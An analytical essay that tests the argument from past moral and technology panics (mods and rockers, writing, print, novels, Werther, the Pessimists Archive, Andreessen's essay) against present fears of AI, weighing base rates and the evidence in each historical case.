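# Past moral and technology panics as evidence about fears of AI

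## What a moral panic is, and the argument from past panics

A moral panic is a surge of public concern about a supposed threat to society's values or safety that is out of proportion to the actual threat. Sociologists in Britain developed the idea around 1970 to explain how newspapers, courts and politicians had reacted to delinquent teenagers and drug users, and later sociologists applied it to immigration, child abuse, street crime and violent films. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses a looser term, "technology panic", for a period in which the population worries intensely about a particular technology. This definition leaves open whether the worry is justified.

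In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter about AI systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Both warnings are about a new technology that has escaped the control of the people who ought to govern it. Orben points out that worry about radio's effects on the young has since practically disappeared, and some writers expect fears of AI to do the same. Their argument, the argument from past panics, is that because most earlier alarms about technology proved false or exaggerated, alarm about AI probably is too.

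### Mods and rockers

The standard account of how a moral panic unfolds comes from *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), by the sociologist Stanley Cohen. It begins with the wet Easter bank holiday of 1964 in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England where the tougher teenagers of East London traditionally gathered. Easter Sunday was the coldest for eighty years, there was little to do, and rumours spread that café owners were refusing to serve young people. Groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones. Some people broke windows and wrecked beach huts, others rode up and down on motorbikes and scooters, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. The local estimate of the damage was £513. Police arrested 97 people and charged 24, including one for fraudulently obtaining sevenpence of credit to buy an ice cream. Only about a tenth of those charged were accused of offences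 involving violence.

Almost every national newspaper featured the story prominently on the Monday, the *Daily Telegraph* under the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". After the next holiday weekend, in May, the *Daily Express* described the beaches at Margate and Brighton as smeared "with blood and violence". Cohen found little more recorded violence at Margate than two stabbings and a man dropped onto a flower bed. The case is instructive partly because there was a real disturbance behind the coverage.

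Besides exaggerating, the press predicted more trouble. Reporters treated its return as certain and asked only where it would happen. When nothing happened at Hastings in 1965, the *Daily Mirror* still ran a story headed "Hastings – Without Them". The press also created symbols. "Clacton" came to mean more than the town, and a fur-collared anorak or a scooter was enough to mark its owner as a delinquent. Mods and Rockers had begun as two styles of dress but had become what Cohen calls folk devils, the people, or sometimes things, treated as the villains in a panic.

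Cohen drew a sequence from this material, and *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) divides it into six steps. A condition, episode or group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The authorities then devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Finally the condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible, so in this model the problem can outlast the panic.

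Newspapers cannot carry a panic through all six steps alone. Critcher identifies three other parties in Cohen's account: the police, courts and politicians, who have the power to act; the public, which in Cohen's interviews both absorbed the media images and doubted them; and the moral entrepreneurs. Moral entrepreneurs, a term Cohen took from the American sociologist Howard Becker, are people or groups that campaign to make society recognise something as a threat and treat it as one. Their campaigns can outlast the excitement. In the Mods and Rockers case, legislators strengthened a drugs law already under way and introduced one on criminal damage in direct response.

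Cohen also argued that the reaction reinforced the behaviour. At Clacton the older rivalry was between Londoners and locals, and the split into Mods and Rockers hardened later, partly because of the publicity. But Critcher reports that such effects were hard to demonstrate, and in a 2002 introduction Cohen called the link between moral panics and folk devils the weakest in the book.

In the same introduction, Cohen explains that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it is imaginary, only that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. He also excludes the scare over BSE ("mad cow disease") because it was mainly about a technical question of risk. People who use the phrase in argument often forget both points. Many alarms about technology are also mainly about technical risk. The fear that a boiler will burst, for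 example, differs in kind from the fear that a novel will corrupt its reader.

### Five criteria, and the trouble with one of them

Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, identify a panic by its features rather than its stages. The first edition, in 1994, listed five criteria. The first is concern, a heightened level of worry about how some group behaves, which should show up in opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying. The second is hostility towards that group as an enemy of respectable society. The third is some consensus, at least within a sizeable segment of the population, that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame. The fourth is disproportionality, meaning that concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant. The fifth is volatility, meaning that the panic erupts suddenly and subsides about as quickly. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral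 panic*, thinks the list leaves out two things that were essential to Cohen: the soul-searching during these episodes, and the conviction that the offending conduct is a symptom of some wider decay. Whether public concern about AI meets the five criteria is a question for later, after the historical cases.

Disproportionality is the most important part of the definition, because it separates a moral panic from ordinary alarm. It is also the hardest to establish. Some critics hold that nobody can measure concern and harm on the same scale, so that "disproportionate" is only the sociologist's opinion. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, answers them with the case of LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called the drug a greater danger than the Vietnam War. The following year the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damages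 chromosomes. The news spread across the country, but a detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Alcohol, meanwhile, which can cause delusions and irreparably harms the unborn, provoked no comparable outrage. Goode also points out that the critics contradict themselves when they say that concern and harm cannot be compared, and then call the public's concern about LSD a rational, measured response to the threat.

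Goode has good evidence of disproportion in the case of LSD, where investigators could check the stories and compare the drug's harms with those of a familiar drug. His more general signs of disproportion apply less well to other cases. They include atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes that people describe as typical, and heated words such as "plague" and "epidemic". A false story is evidence against the alarm that relied on it. Heated language is much weaker evidence, since people also use it about real dangers. Cohen gives the hypothetical example of a country that complains of a flood of bogus asylum seekers when the true number is about 200 a year. That claim is plainly out of proportion because the asylum seekers can be counted. Nobody can count the harms of something that has not happened yet, so anyone who calls a fear of it disproportionate needs an independent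 estimate of the danger.

### Media panics

In the 1990s, the Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner proposed the narrower idea of a media panic, which is a technology panic about a new medium, usually centred on its effects on children and young people. Media panics are unusual in that the media both start and carry the discussion, as when newspapers warn their readers about films or television warns its viewers about the internet. The debate is emotional and treats the medium as simply good or simply bad. Those who lead it often have a professional or religious stake in how young people spend their time. When a newer medium arrives, the old one becomes respectable and the debate begins again. *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* presents the idea as an adaptation of Cohen's model. The main change is that the villain is a device or a type of story instead of a gang, while the children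 who use it appear mostly as victims.

People noticed early that these fears recur. Orben records that Gruenberg, in the 1935 piece where she called radio an intruder, also remarked that films, the car, the telephone, sensational newspapers and cheap paperbacks had each frightened parents in their turn. Her observation could already have supported an argument from past panics, though she was worried about radio herself.

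### The argument, premise by premise

In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. A base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm has gone off forty times, thirty-nine times because of burnt toast and once because of a fire. The forty alarms are the reference class, and the base rate of fire is one in forty. That is a sensible first guess at the chance of a fire the next time the alarm goes off.

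The argument from past panics treats public alarm about technology in the same way:

1. Many technologies, when they were new, met with widespread alarm.
2. Most of those alarms proved false or greatly exaggerated.
3. Present alarm about AI belongs in the same reference class as those earlier alarms.

Strong conclusion: the fears about AI are false.

The weak conclusion is that, before looking at evidence specific to AI, we should consider the fears less likely to be true than the amount of alarm would suggest.

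The strong conclusion does not follow, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and none of the three premises shows that AI is not one of them. The weak conclusion is reasonable if the premises hold, and the serious disagreement is over how large the discount should be and how quickly other evidence should outweigh it. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at four in the morning when nobody is cooking, and that this is a hundred times likelier if there is a fire than if there is not. The odds of fire then rise from 1:39 to 100:39, a probability of about 72 per cent. Discounting the probability also does not justify ignoring the warning. Even after 39 false alarms from burnt toast, most people still get up and look, because checking takes little effort and a fire can do serious harm.

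The first premise is easy to support, especially with collections such as the Pessimists Archive, which gathers old newspaper alarms about technology online. The second depends on which alarms were counted. If the collector chose them because they look silly now, the high share of false alarms reflects that choice, an error statisticians call selection bias. The third premise requires fears of AI to resemble past alarms in whatever makes an alarm come true or fail, and a similar tone is weak evidence of that.

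Disproportionality is part of what "moral panic" means, so a person who calls the fear of AI a moral panic and concludes that it is exaggerated has assumed the conclusion, usually by accident. Garland observes that people now commonly use the label in public debate to deflate a worry. For the argument to prove anything, its reference class has to consist of technology panics, whether or not the fears came true. Dangers that caused little alarm matter too. Goode's comparison of LSD with alcohol suggests that the public worries too much about some dangers and too little about others. If so, the amount of alarm about a new technology is an equally bad reason to believe the fears or to dismiss them.

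### Three kinds of fear about AI

"Fear of AI" covers at least three different predictions, and a past case may be relevant to one but have little to do with the others.

One fear is that AI will harm minds and morals. People worry, for example, that chatbots will make children lonely or dependent, or that students who have a machine write their essays will never learn to think. Media panics are the obvious comparison for this fear.

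Another fear is that AI will harm jobs and institutions, by causing mass unemployment or by leaving voters and courts unable to tell real recordings from forged ones. The closest precedents are old alarms about machinery and automation.

The remaining fear is that AI systems will kill everyone or permanently take control of decisions away from humans. Philosophers call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Gruenberg's sentence about radio resembles the one in the open letter, but she was not worried about anything like this.

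### Four questions for each case

The second and third premises are historical claims, and we can compare the cases only if we ask the same questions about each.

1. Who raised the alarm? A bishop, a rival trade and an engineer who has seen the machine fail know different things and want different things.
2. What did they predict? "This will ruin the young" can hardly fail, while "this will kill passengers" can. Later retellings also tend to keep the wildest version of a warning and lose the moderate one.
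3. What happened? The predicted harm may never have come, or may have come on a smaller scale. It may also have stayed away because people heeded the warning, and such a case does not belong among the false alarms.
4. Why did the alarm end? Cohen admitted that his own early answers were guesswork: boredom, a turn of fashion, a danger that fizzled out, campaigners who had cried wolf once too often. Reassuring evidence is only one way for worry to stop. Another is habituation, in which people get used to a thing and cease to be alarmed by it although its harms continue.

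## The Pessimists Archive and its use against fears of AI

Many people who make the argument from past panics point to the Pessimists Archive, which began as a blog and became a podcast. Product Hunt's *The makers behind Pessimists Archive Podcast* lists the first episode, on the Sony Walkman, under September 2016 and names Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, as the podcast's maker. Jason Feifer, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Entrepreneur*, wrote, produced and presented the show. It covered subjects including the umbrella, the lift and the teddy bear, and Timber's *A Breakthrough in Growth From Advertising* put its audience at 50,000 an episode. Around January 2021 the podcast was renamed Build For Tomorrow because, according to its Chartable listing, an optimistic show needed an optimistic name. A website, a newsletter and a social media feed still use the old name, and Anslow writes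 most of the newsletter.

The Pessimists Archive website offers the history of old fears as an "antidote to fear of the new". It also warns against "incumbent protectionism", meaning established trades using public fear to keep out a rival. Readers can send in clippings. A typical clipping appears with little more than the headline, newspaper, date and page. Longer posts join several clippings into a story, and recent ones often end with a question about a current technology.

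### What a clipping proves

One of the top posts on the Pessimists Archive newsletter is a headline from page 9 of North Dakota's *Bismarck Tribune* of 20 January 1987: "Students flee field as computer 'fad fades'". Anyone can check that the newspaper ran it, and it is funny now because of what computers later became. The headline was wrong to call computers a fad, but it was right about students, and it expresses no fear of computers. According to the US Department of Education, American bachelor's degrees in computer science fell from about 42,000 in 1986 to about 25,000 in 1991.

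*Pessimists Aloud*, an audio series by Pessimists Archive, features a *New York Times* piece from October 1903 whose writer guessed that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. The writer wrongly thought the technology was far off, so the piece is poor evidence against people who think dangerous AI may be close.

Anslow's *The Forgotten War on the Walkman* (Pessimists Archive, 2025) describes how critics thought the device would cut people off from one another, and how American states restricted headphones on the road after a number of accidents. Woodbridge, New Jersey, banned crossing the street while wearing them, punishable by a fine and up to two weeks in jail. A retiree named Oscar Gross put on a pair that was not plugged into anything, crossed the street in front of a police sergeant and received the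 first citation. He planned to take the case to the Supreme Court but backed out after a pedestrian wearing headphones died crossing the street.

Anslow calls that sort of tragedy an unavoidable consequence of freedom. He therefore accepts that there was a risk, but judges that it was worth taking. The post shows that people were alarmed and that one town passed a silly law, but it gives no count of accidents, so a reader cannot tell whether the fear about traffic was out of proportion. California still forbids drivers and cyclists to cover both ears. The fear about isolation is harder to check, though one reader commented under the post that today's earbuds had proved the critics right.

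In Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), Anslow compares Claude Mythos with SATAN. Mythos is an AI model that finds security flaws in software, and Anthropic had restricted it to selected users. SATAN was a free program, released in April 1995, that searched networks for weak points. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, thought the internet was about to be "completely wrecked". People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within weeks, and the internet survived. This is one of the archive's better entries, because Parker's prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong and Anslow includes facts that complicate his comparison. Dan Farmer, who co-wrote SATAN, had said that the release would seriously damage some people, and the internet never became as secure as he had hoped.

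It is less clear how much this precedent applies to Mythos. SATAN looked for kinds of weakness that experts already knew about. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos had made a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. Anslow ends by asking whether it is different this time, but we cannot answer that from 1995 clippings because it depends on what Mythos can do.

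### The archive enters the AI debate

The newsletter took up AI in the spring of 2023. In March Anslow published a history of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs. In a guest post, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, McKenzie (2023) compared Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The famines did not come, because farming improved faster than the population grew. But India carried out forced sterilisations and China adopted its one-child policy, both of which McKenzie attributes to ideas like Ehrlich's. The comparison is a useful reminder that acting on a false alarm can do terrible harm. McKenzie also fairly asks by what date people who predict doom would admit to being wrong. However, Ehrlich is a single case, chosen because his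 prediction failed, and it failed for agricultural reasons that have little bearing on AI.

On 3 June Anslow published an essay on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned about thinking machines decades earlier. Three days later Marc Andreessen linked to Anslow's essay in one of his own, which did more than any other to bring the archive into the debate over AI.

### Andreessen's argument

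Andreessen is a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, had a political purpose. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, he wrote its 7,000 words because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence has improved almost everything people care about, and AI will add to it. The likely benefits are therefore enormous.
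2. Every new technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. The Pessimists Archive has documented the pattern.
3. Many technologies did lead to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about.
4. A moral panic is nevertheless irrational by nature. It inflates what may be a legitimate concern and makes serious problems harder to confront.
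5. The present alarm about AI is a moral panic, and various people are using it to demand new laws.
6. The fears, taken one at a time, are mostly mistaken, so companies should build AI as fast as they can.

In the third step, Andreessen concedes that alarm can accompany a real danger, so the archive cannot show whether the alarm about AI does. He gets from there to the fifth step by calling the alarm a moral panic, which assumes what he needs to show. His argument therefore depends on the sixth step, where he considers five fears separately.

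Andreessen's historical argument is strongest on jobs. He points out that people predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. This is evidence about outcomes, which a collection of worried headlines cannot provide. He also argues that machines lower prices and that people spend what they save on other things, which somebody has to make. On inequality, he argues that the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everyone. He treats the fear that AI will ruin society largely as a pretext for censorship. He accepts that AI will help criminals and hostile governments, and proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence.

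Andreessen hardly uses the historical record when he discusses extinction. His main argument is that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and so has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. This does not answer people who fear that a machine will carry out a badly chosen instruction too well, which Wiener already worried about in 1949. Andreessen also complains that nobody has said what would falsify the prediction of extinction. It is reasonable to ask that of the people making the prediction, but being hard to test does not make it false.

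Andreessen also sorts supporters of AI regulation by motive, using the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economics of regulation. Baptists supported American Prohibition because they thought drink was wicked, while bootleggers profited because it closed down their legal competitors. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. He also counts paid AI safety researchers as bootleggers. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big American banks did when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis.

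This is a serious warning about regulation, but Andreessen says it applies "even when the Baptists are right", so it does not show whether they are. He promises to consider the arguments on their merits, then spends much of the passage on extinction describing AI risk as an apocalypse cult. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who like Andreessen does not believe that AI will kill everyone, objects in notes on a copy of the essay that this does not answer the arguments.

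### Endorsements and later essays

On its newsletter site, the Pessimists Archive quotes Andreessen and two well-known academics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. In May 2019, before the current argument about AI, Pinker called the archive "invaluable" for putting technology panics in perspective. Ng wrote about AI directly in November 2023, wondering whether the archive would one day feature statements about human extinction. He praised it for documenting alarm over "beneficial innovations" such as electricity and bicycles. That description leaves out alarms over innovations that did great harm. Whether the clippings are a fair sample is a separate question.

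Anslow has continued to look for precedents. One essay is about the US government once classing an Apple computer as a munition, and the summary on Freethink raises the question of whether today's AI rules will look as dated. In March 2026, when New York was considering a bill against AI legal advice, Anslow wrote about the state's 1936 ban on free legal advice over the radio. An October 2026 essay was about a computer-assisted proof that divided mathematicians in 1976.

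Anslow does not dismiss every fear. In *New Podcast*, McBride advertised an interview about "the only AI fear to take seriously", but people had to watch it to learn which fear that was. So even the archive's curator thinks at least one fear about AI must be judged on something besides the record of past panics.

### From panic to policy

Writers at think tanks have turned the argument into advice for legislators. Adam Thierer, now of the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, gave an influential version in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). A "technopanic" is a moral panic about a technology, so the word implies exaggeration, unlike Orben's "technology panic". Thierer argues that people who inflate a threat create demand for precautionary rules, which restrict a technology before anyone has shown that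 it does harm. The loss is easy to miss because it consists of useful things that nobody builds. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer recommends allowing inventions by default and dealing with problems as they arise, unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

Fixing problems after they arise is sensible advice about headphones, because a town can change its rules once the first accidents happen. It works badly for extinction, since nobody would be left to deal with the problem. Whether the advice applies to that fear depends on Thierer's exception, and on what counts as a compelling case.

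Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, and Alan McQuinn draw public fear of a new technology as a curve in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015). Fear starts low, climbs as campaigners and the press spread warnings, falls as people become familiar with the technology, and flattens out when they move on. Castro and Patrick Grady applied the idea to AI in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) and advised caution in regulating it. Their advice has some merit, because legislators can write foolish rules during a scare, as the Woodbridge law shows. But the curve measures fear, not harm, so it falls in the same way whether a danger was imaginary or people got used to it.

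Others reach similar conclusions. The Cato Institute (2024) placed AI in a line of technologies that provoked moral panic. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* credits America's lead in the digital economy partly to light regulation of the internet. R Street Institute's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* points out that defenders can use AI against people who abuse it, much as spam filters fight spam. This last argument is about how AI works, so its strength doesn't depend on the history of past panics.

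### What the archive is good for

The best argument for the archive is that it corrects the illusion that today's fears are new. Anslow observes that nostalgia makes people forget how much they once resisted things that are now familiar. The archive records, for example, that fake photographs of the US president led to calls for regulation in 1912, so the fear that forgery makes photographs impossible to trust is not new. Forgery may still be a worse problem now, but anyone who thinks so has to explain what has changed, such as the cost of making a fake or the number of people who can make one. The archive also shows that people who raise an alarm may have their own interests to protect. In 1936, for example, legal associations protested against free legal advice on the radio.

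The same suspicion applies to the people who use the archive. Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* that AI is central to many of the start-ups in which Andreessen invests. According to its website, the archive's supporters back it in the name of "defending technological progress". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that campaigns on AI policy, sponsored the SATAN post. Castro's employer takes money from technology companies. By Andreessen's standard, anyone paid to spread fear of AI is probably a bootlegger, so he should count as one too, since he makes money when AI companies grow.

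These financial interests don't make the clippings false. The *Bismarck Tribune* printed its headline regardless of who pays for the website, and the merits of Andreessen's argument about jobs don't depend on who makes it. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would also refute the warnings from people whose salaries depend on AI safety research. But an interest does give us a reason to ask what a collector has left out. Jacobs asked both Andreessen and the archive whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would turn out badly and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

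## Writing, print and the novel

Histories of technology panics often begin with Plato. Orben, for example, mentions Greek philosophers' worries about writing before she turns to novels and radio. The best-known passage comes from the *Phaedrus*, Plato's fourth-century BC dialogue about the art of speaking. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows his invention, writing, to King Thamus and promises that it will improve people's memories and make them wiser. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memories because they can rely on written marks. He adds that they will read a great deal without being taught, and so will appear to know things they do not understand.

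Socrates himself adds that written words are like figures in a painting, which look alive but cannot answer questions. A text also reaches both people who can follow it and people who cannot, and its author is not there to defend it. Socrates prefers conversation because a teacher can choose a suitable pupil, answer objections and find out whether the pupil has understood.

This is a philosophical argument about what it takes to know something. If knowing a thing means being able to explain and defend it, nobody can gain knowledge just by owning a copy of the right words. Socrates does not suggest restricting writing, and Plato made the argument in writing himself. Socrates also allows that a wise man may write for amusement or to store up reminders for his old age. Phaedrus teases him for making up stories about Egypt. The Greeks had already used an alphabet for several centuries, and the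 dialogue shows no sign of the public concern, hostility or sudden excitement that Goode and Ben-Yehuda look for in a moral panic.

Thamus was right that people would come to rely on written reminders. Vincent of Beauvais, who compiled a huge encyclopedia in 1255, explained that there were too many books, time was too short and memory was slippery. In 1548 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner recommended indexes partly because they helped readers recall what they had already read. But Blair (2003) warns in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* against imagining that medieval readers mostly pored over a few memorised texts, since good readers have probably always read in several ways.

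It is much harder to test whether writing gave people the appearance of wisdom without the substance. Some readers do mistake familiarity for understanding. But writing lets people check a long argument line by line and correct it after its author has died, which is hard to do from memory. Critics now make a similar complaint about chatbots, though chatbots, unlike written texts, can answer questions.

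### Too many books

Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim in western Germany, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492, about forty years after Gutenberg began printing in Mainz. He wanted monks to keep copying books by hand, because copying fixed their minds on scripture and kept them from idleness. He also thought that parchment would last a thousand years but a printed paper book perhaps two hundred. He was wrong about paper, since many books from the 1490s are still readable. He had a better case about the monks, who did lose a spiritual discipline when copying became unnecessary. Trithemius was still willing to use the press, and had his own treatise printed in 1494.

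Other scholars worried that there were too many books. In 1545 Gessner published a catalogue of all the books he knew of. In the preface he complained of their "confusing and harmful abundance" and called on kings and scholars to do something about it. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the growing number of books would make Europe as barbarous as it had been after the fall of Rome, unless someone separated the useful ones from the rest. He hoped to do this with the work he was introducing, a nine-volume collection of judgements on books.

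As Blair shows, this complaint is older than print. Seneca mocked Romans who owned more books than they could read. But private libraries did grow. A French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century typically owned about sixty books. A hundred years later Montaigne owned about a thousand, which was exceptional for the time, and in the early eighteenth century Montesquieu had more than three thousand.

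Readers coped by reading selectively, taking notes and using reference books. Gessner said his alphabetical work on animals was meant to be consulted occasionally, since reading it from beginning to end would be tedious. One owner of a 1508 edition of Erasmus's *Adages* was so frustrated by its jumbled list of 257 headings that they wrote an alphabetical index to the list. Some scholars blamed these shortcuts for a decline in learning. In the seventeenth century, Meric Casaubon recommended tireless reading of good authors instead.

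Baillet predicted barbarism unless people sorted the books. People did sort them and barbarism did not follow, so his warning is not a clear case of a false alarm. But the people who complained don't deserve all the credit for the sorting, because alphabetical indexes and large compilations had already appeared in the thirteenth century.

### Heresy and the censors

Scholars who complained of overload were worried about the number of books, which would have been a problem even if every book had been true. Popes and kings feared instead that a single pamphlet might lead people into heresy or rebellion. The Jesuit Antonio Possevino recommended a small library purged of harmful works, which would have addressed both concerns. But Gessner wanted readers to be able to find books, and the Church put his own works on its Index of Prohibited Books because he was a Protestant.

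In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses the history of print to argue against special laws for new technologies, including AI. In his account, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Church at first welcomed printing as a "divine art" that would help spread the faith. Then printers rapidly copied Martin Luther's Ninety-five Theses of 1517, and a local protest became a challenge to the Church across Europe. Church authorities required approval before publication and drew up the Index of prohibited books. The English Crown licensed printers and books, partly because readers might already have countless copies of a seditious pamphlet by the time officials identified it. The court of Star Chamber could punish offenders with fines, prison or mutilation.

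The turn from welcome to fear was less tidy than this suggests, since Pope Innocent VIII had already ordered prior approval of books in 1487. The authorities also understood fairly well what they feared, though Dickinson describes them as regulating the unknown. They expected an uncontrolled press to spread heresy and sedition, and it did. Western Christianity split, and Europeans fought religious wars for more than a century. Print was only one of the causes, but it helped reformers reach the public without going through the Church. Dickinson is more convincing when he says that rulers claimed to be protecting the public when they were protecting their own power. That is a good objection to censorship, but it does not show that the censors' prediction was false.

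Print also helped to spread witch-hunting, and the censors did little to stop it. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. Belief in witches was ancient, but in 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook in which he portrayed witches as a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to investigate them, including by torture. By 1650 printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions.

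Records from 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire show that about a quarter held a witch trial. A statistical model covering 1400 to 1650 relates the date of each city's first trial to the number of *Malleus* editions from the previous ten years, while allowing for nearby trials, trade links, religious battles, weather and local government. When there were about 2.8 recent editions, rather than the average of about 1.1, the odds that a city would hold its first trial in a given year were roughly 30 per cent higher. Cities were also more likely to start holding trials when others nearby had done so, or when they had strong trade links. Unusual weather made no clear difference, although some historians have blamed failed harvests for the trials.

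The figure of 30 per cent is weaker evidence about print than it looks, because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed over the same decades could have produced the pattern. Cities closer to places that had printed the *Malleus* were no more likely to hold trials, though books travel and nobody knows where most copies went. Printers may also have been meeting an existing demand, but only five of the nine cities that printed the book held trials. Officials' use of the book is more direct evidence. Nuremberg's city council consulted it in 1489, and authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the early 1580s. Print therefore probably made the persecution worse, but nobody can say by how much.

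Kramer's book carried a papal bull against witches and an endorsement from theologians in Cologne. Censors looking for heresy had little reason to stop a book presented as an attack on it. A history of print that includes only the famous warnings would leave out the harm Kramer's book did.

### The reading mania

In the eighteenth century, people began to worry that reading for pleasure harmed readers. German writers called the supposed disease *Lesewut* (reading rage) or *Lesesucht* (reading addiction). The debate was liveliest in Germany in the last decades of the century, when women, young people and the lower classes seemed to be taking up daily reading (Mäkinen 2013, *Leselust, Goût de la Lecture, Love of Reading*). Educated people thought these new readers lacked the self-control to read safely.

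Some people were both proud of reading and worried about it. German History Intersections' *About a Reading Society in Lüneburg* presents an anonymous report on a club of 90 to 100 members that acquired 300 to 400 books a year. The writer believed that greater knowledge had refined people's manners, but warned that "false" reading was dangerous, especially for women and people outside the elite.

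In Britain the complaints were mainly about novels. *'This Pestiferous Reading'* (Kelly, 1985) collects many made between 1770 and 1830. In 1792 the author of a book on adultery and prostitution blamed novels for the growth of both, because they made charming rakes look generous, and was alarmed that even servant girls knew the fashionable romances. A contributor to the *Gentleman's Magazine* warned in 1797 that a young woman who read novels would never enjoy any other kind of book. Critics also worried about men. In 1821 a Liverpool magazine told the supposedly true story of a young businessman who read novels until he went bankrupt, and two weeks later another writer there compared the habit to heavy drinking.

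Kelly explains the hostility to novels by class. Their main readers were the professional and upper-middle classes, who were becoming richer and more confident but imitated the gentry. Novels offered them stories of love affairs, titles and country houses. Critics who complained about morals were therefore often also complaining that aristocratic values were spreading down the social scale. One reader in 1793 was annoyed that a tailor's daughter now talked of "swains and sentiments" as easily as a fine lady. Kelly's account explains who was alarmed and why, but not whether novels had the effects that critics described.

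Vogorinčić (2008), in *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England*, argues that the English reaction had all the key elements of a moral panic. It certainly had moral entrepreneurs and a folk devil. It fits the volatility criterion less well, since disapproval of novels went back to the seventeenth century and stayed at its height for decades. Disproportionality is hard to assess because there are no good figures to compare with the concern. The 1792 writer cited the growing numbers of novels and elopements and assumed that the novels had caused the elopements.

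Historians disagree about whether the German mania existed. Mäkinen reports that some regard the debate as a reactionary plot to put the lower classes back in their place, and he concludes only that the debate was real. In Britain, novels were popular enough to support circulating libraries, which rented them out by the volume. Disapproval there began to weaken with the success of Sir Walter Scott, whose novels were well informed and politically conservative. It weakened even though nobody had disproved the claim that novels caused adultery. Drotner's account of media panics would suggest that people accept an old medium only once they have a newer one to worry about, but the British did not need one to accept novels.

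### The suicides after Werther

Critics made their most serious charge against Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), which they blamed for suicides among young people. In the novel, a young man falls in love with a woman promised to someone else and kills himself. The book was an enormous success, and some readers copied Werther's blue tailcoat and yellow waistcoat. Within months of publication, a newspaper printed concerns about the consequences. Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide* reports that Leipzig banned the costume in 1775, and that authorities in Italy, Denmark and parts of Germany banned the book.

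There is some evidence that readers imitated Werther. In 1777 newspapers reported the suicide of a lovesick 17-year-old in Kiel, who had left the novel on his table and a note asking to be buried like Werther. The following year Christel von Lassberg, a young woman at Weimar, where Goethe lived, died in the river Ilm, reportedly with a copy in her pocket. Goethe wrote in 1814 that some of his friends had thought they must turn poetry into reality, and that this later spread from a few people to the general public.

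But the evidence for an epidemic of imitation suicides is poor. Earlier writers had blamed the novel for 19 suicides. Pessimists Archive counts only two with a direct link to it. In ten others, the only evidence was that the person owned a copy, which proves very little because the book was a bestseller. A search of digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers from 1774 onwards produced 7,473 results, but only 12 articles about particular imitation suicides. Those articles added eight cases, the last in 1903. Researchers have since rejected one famous case, that of a Fräulein von Ickstatt in Munich.

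The newspapers may also have left cases out. In 1777 one of them said it knew of other deaths but would not report them, to spare the families. There are no reliable suicide statistics for the period, so nobody can rule out an increase. The novel probably contributed to several deaths, but no one has shown that it caused a wave of them. People still repeat the claim as fact. *Anomie or Imitation?*, a study of celebrity suicides in 34 countries, states in its introduction that Werther's death increased real suicides in Europe.

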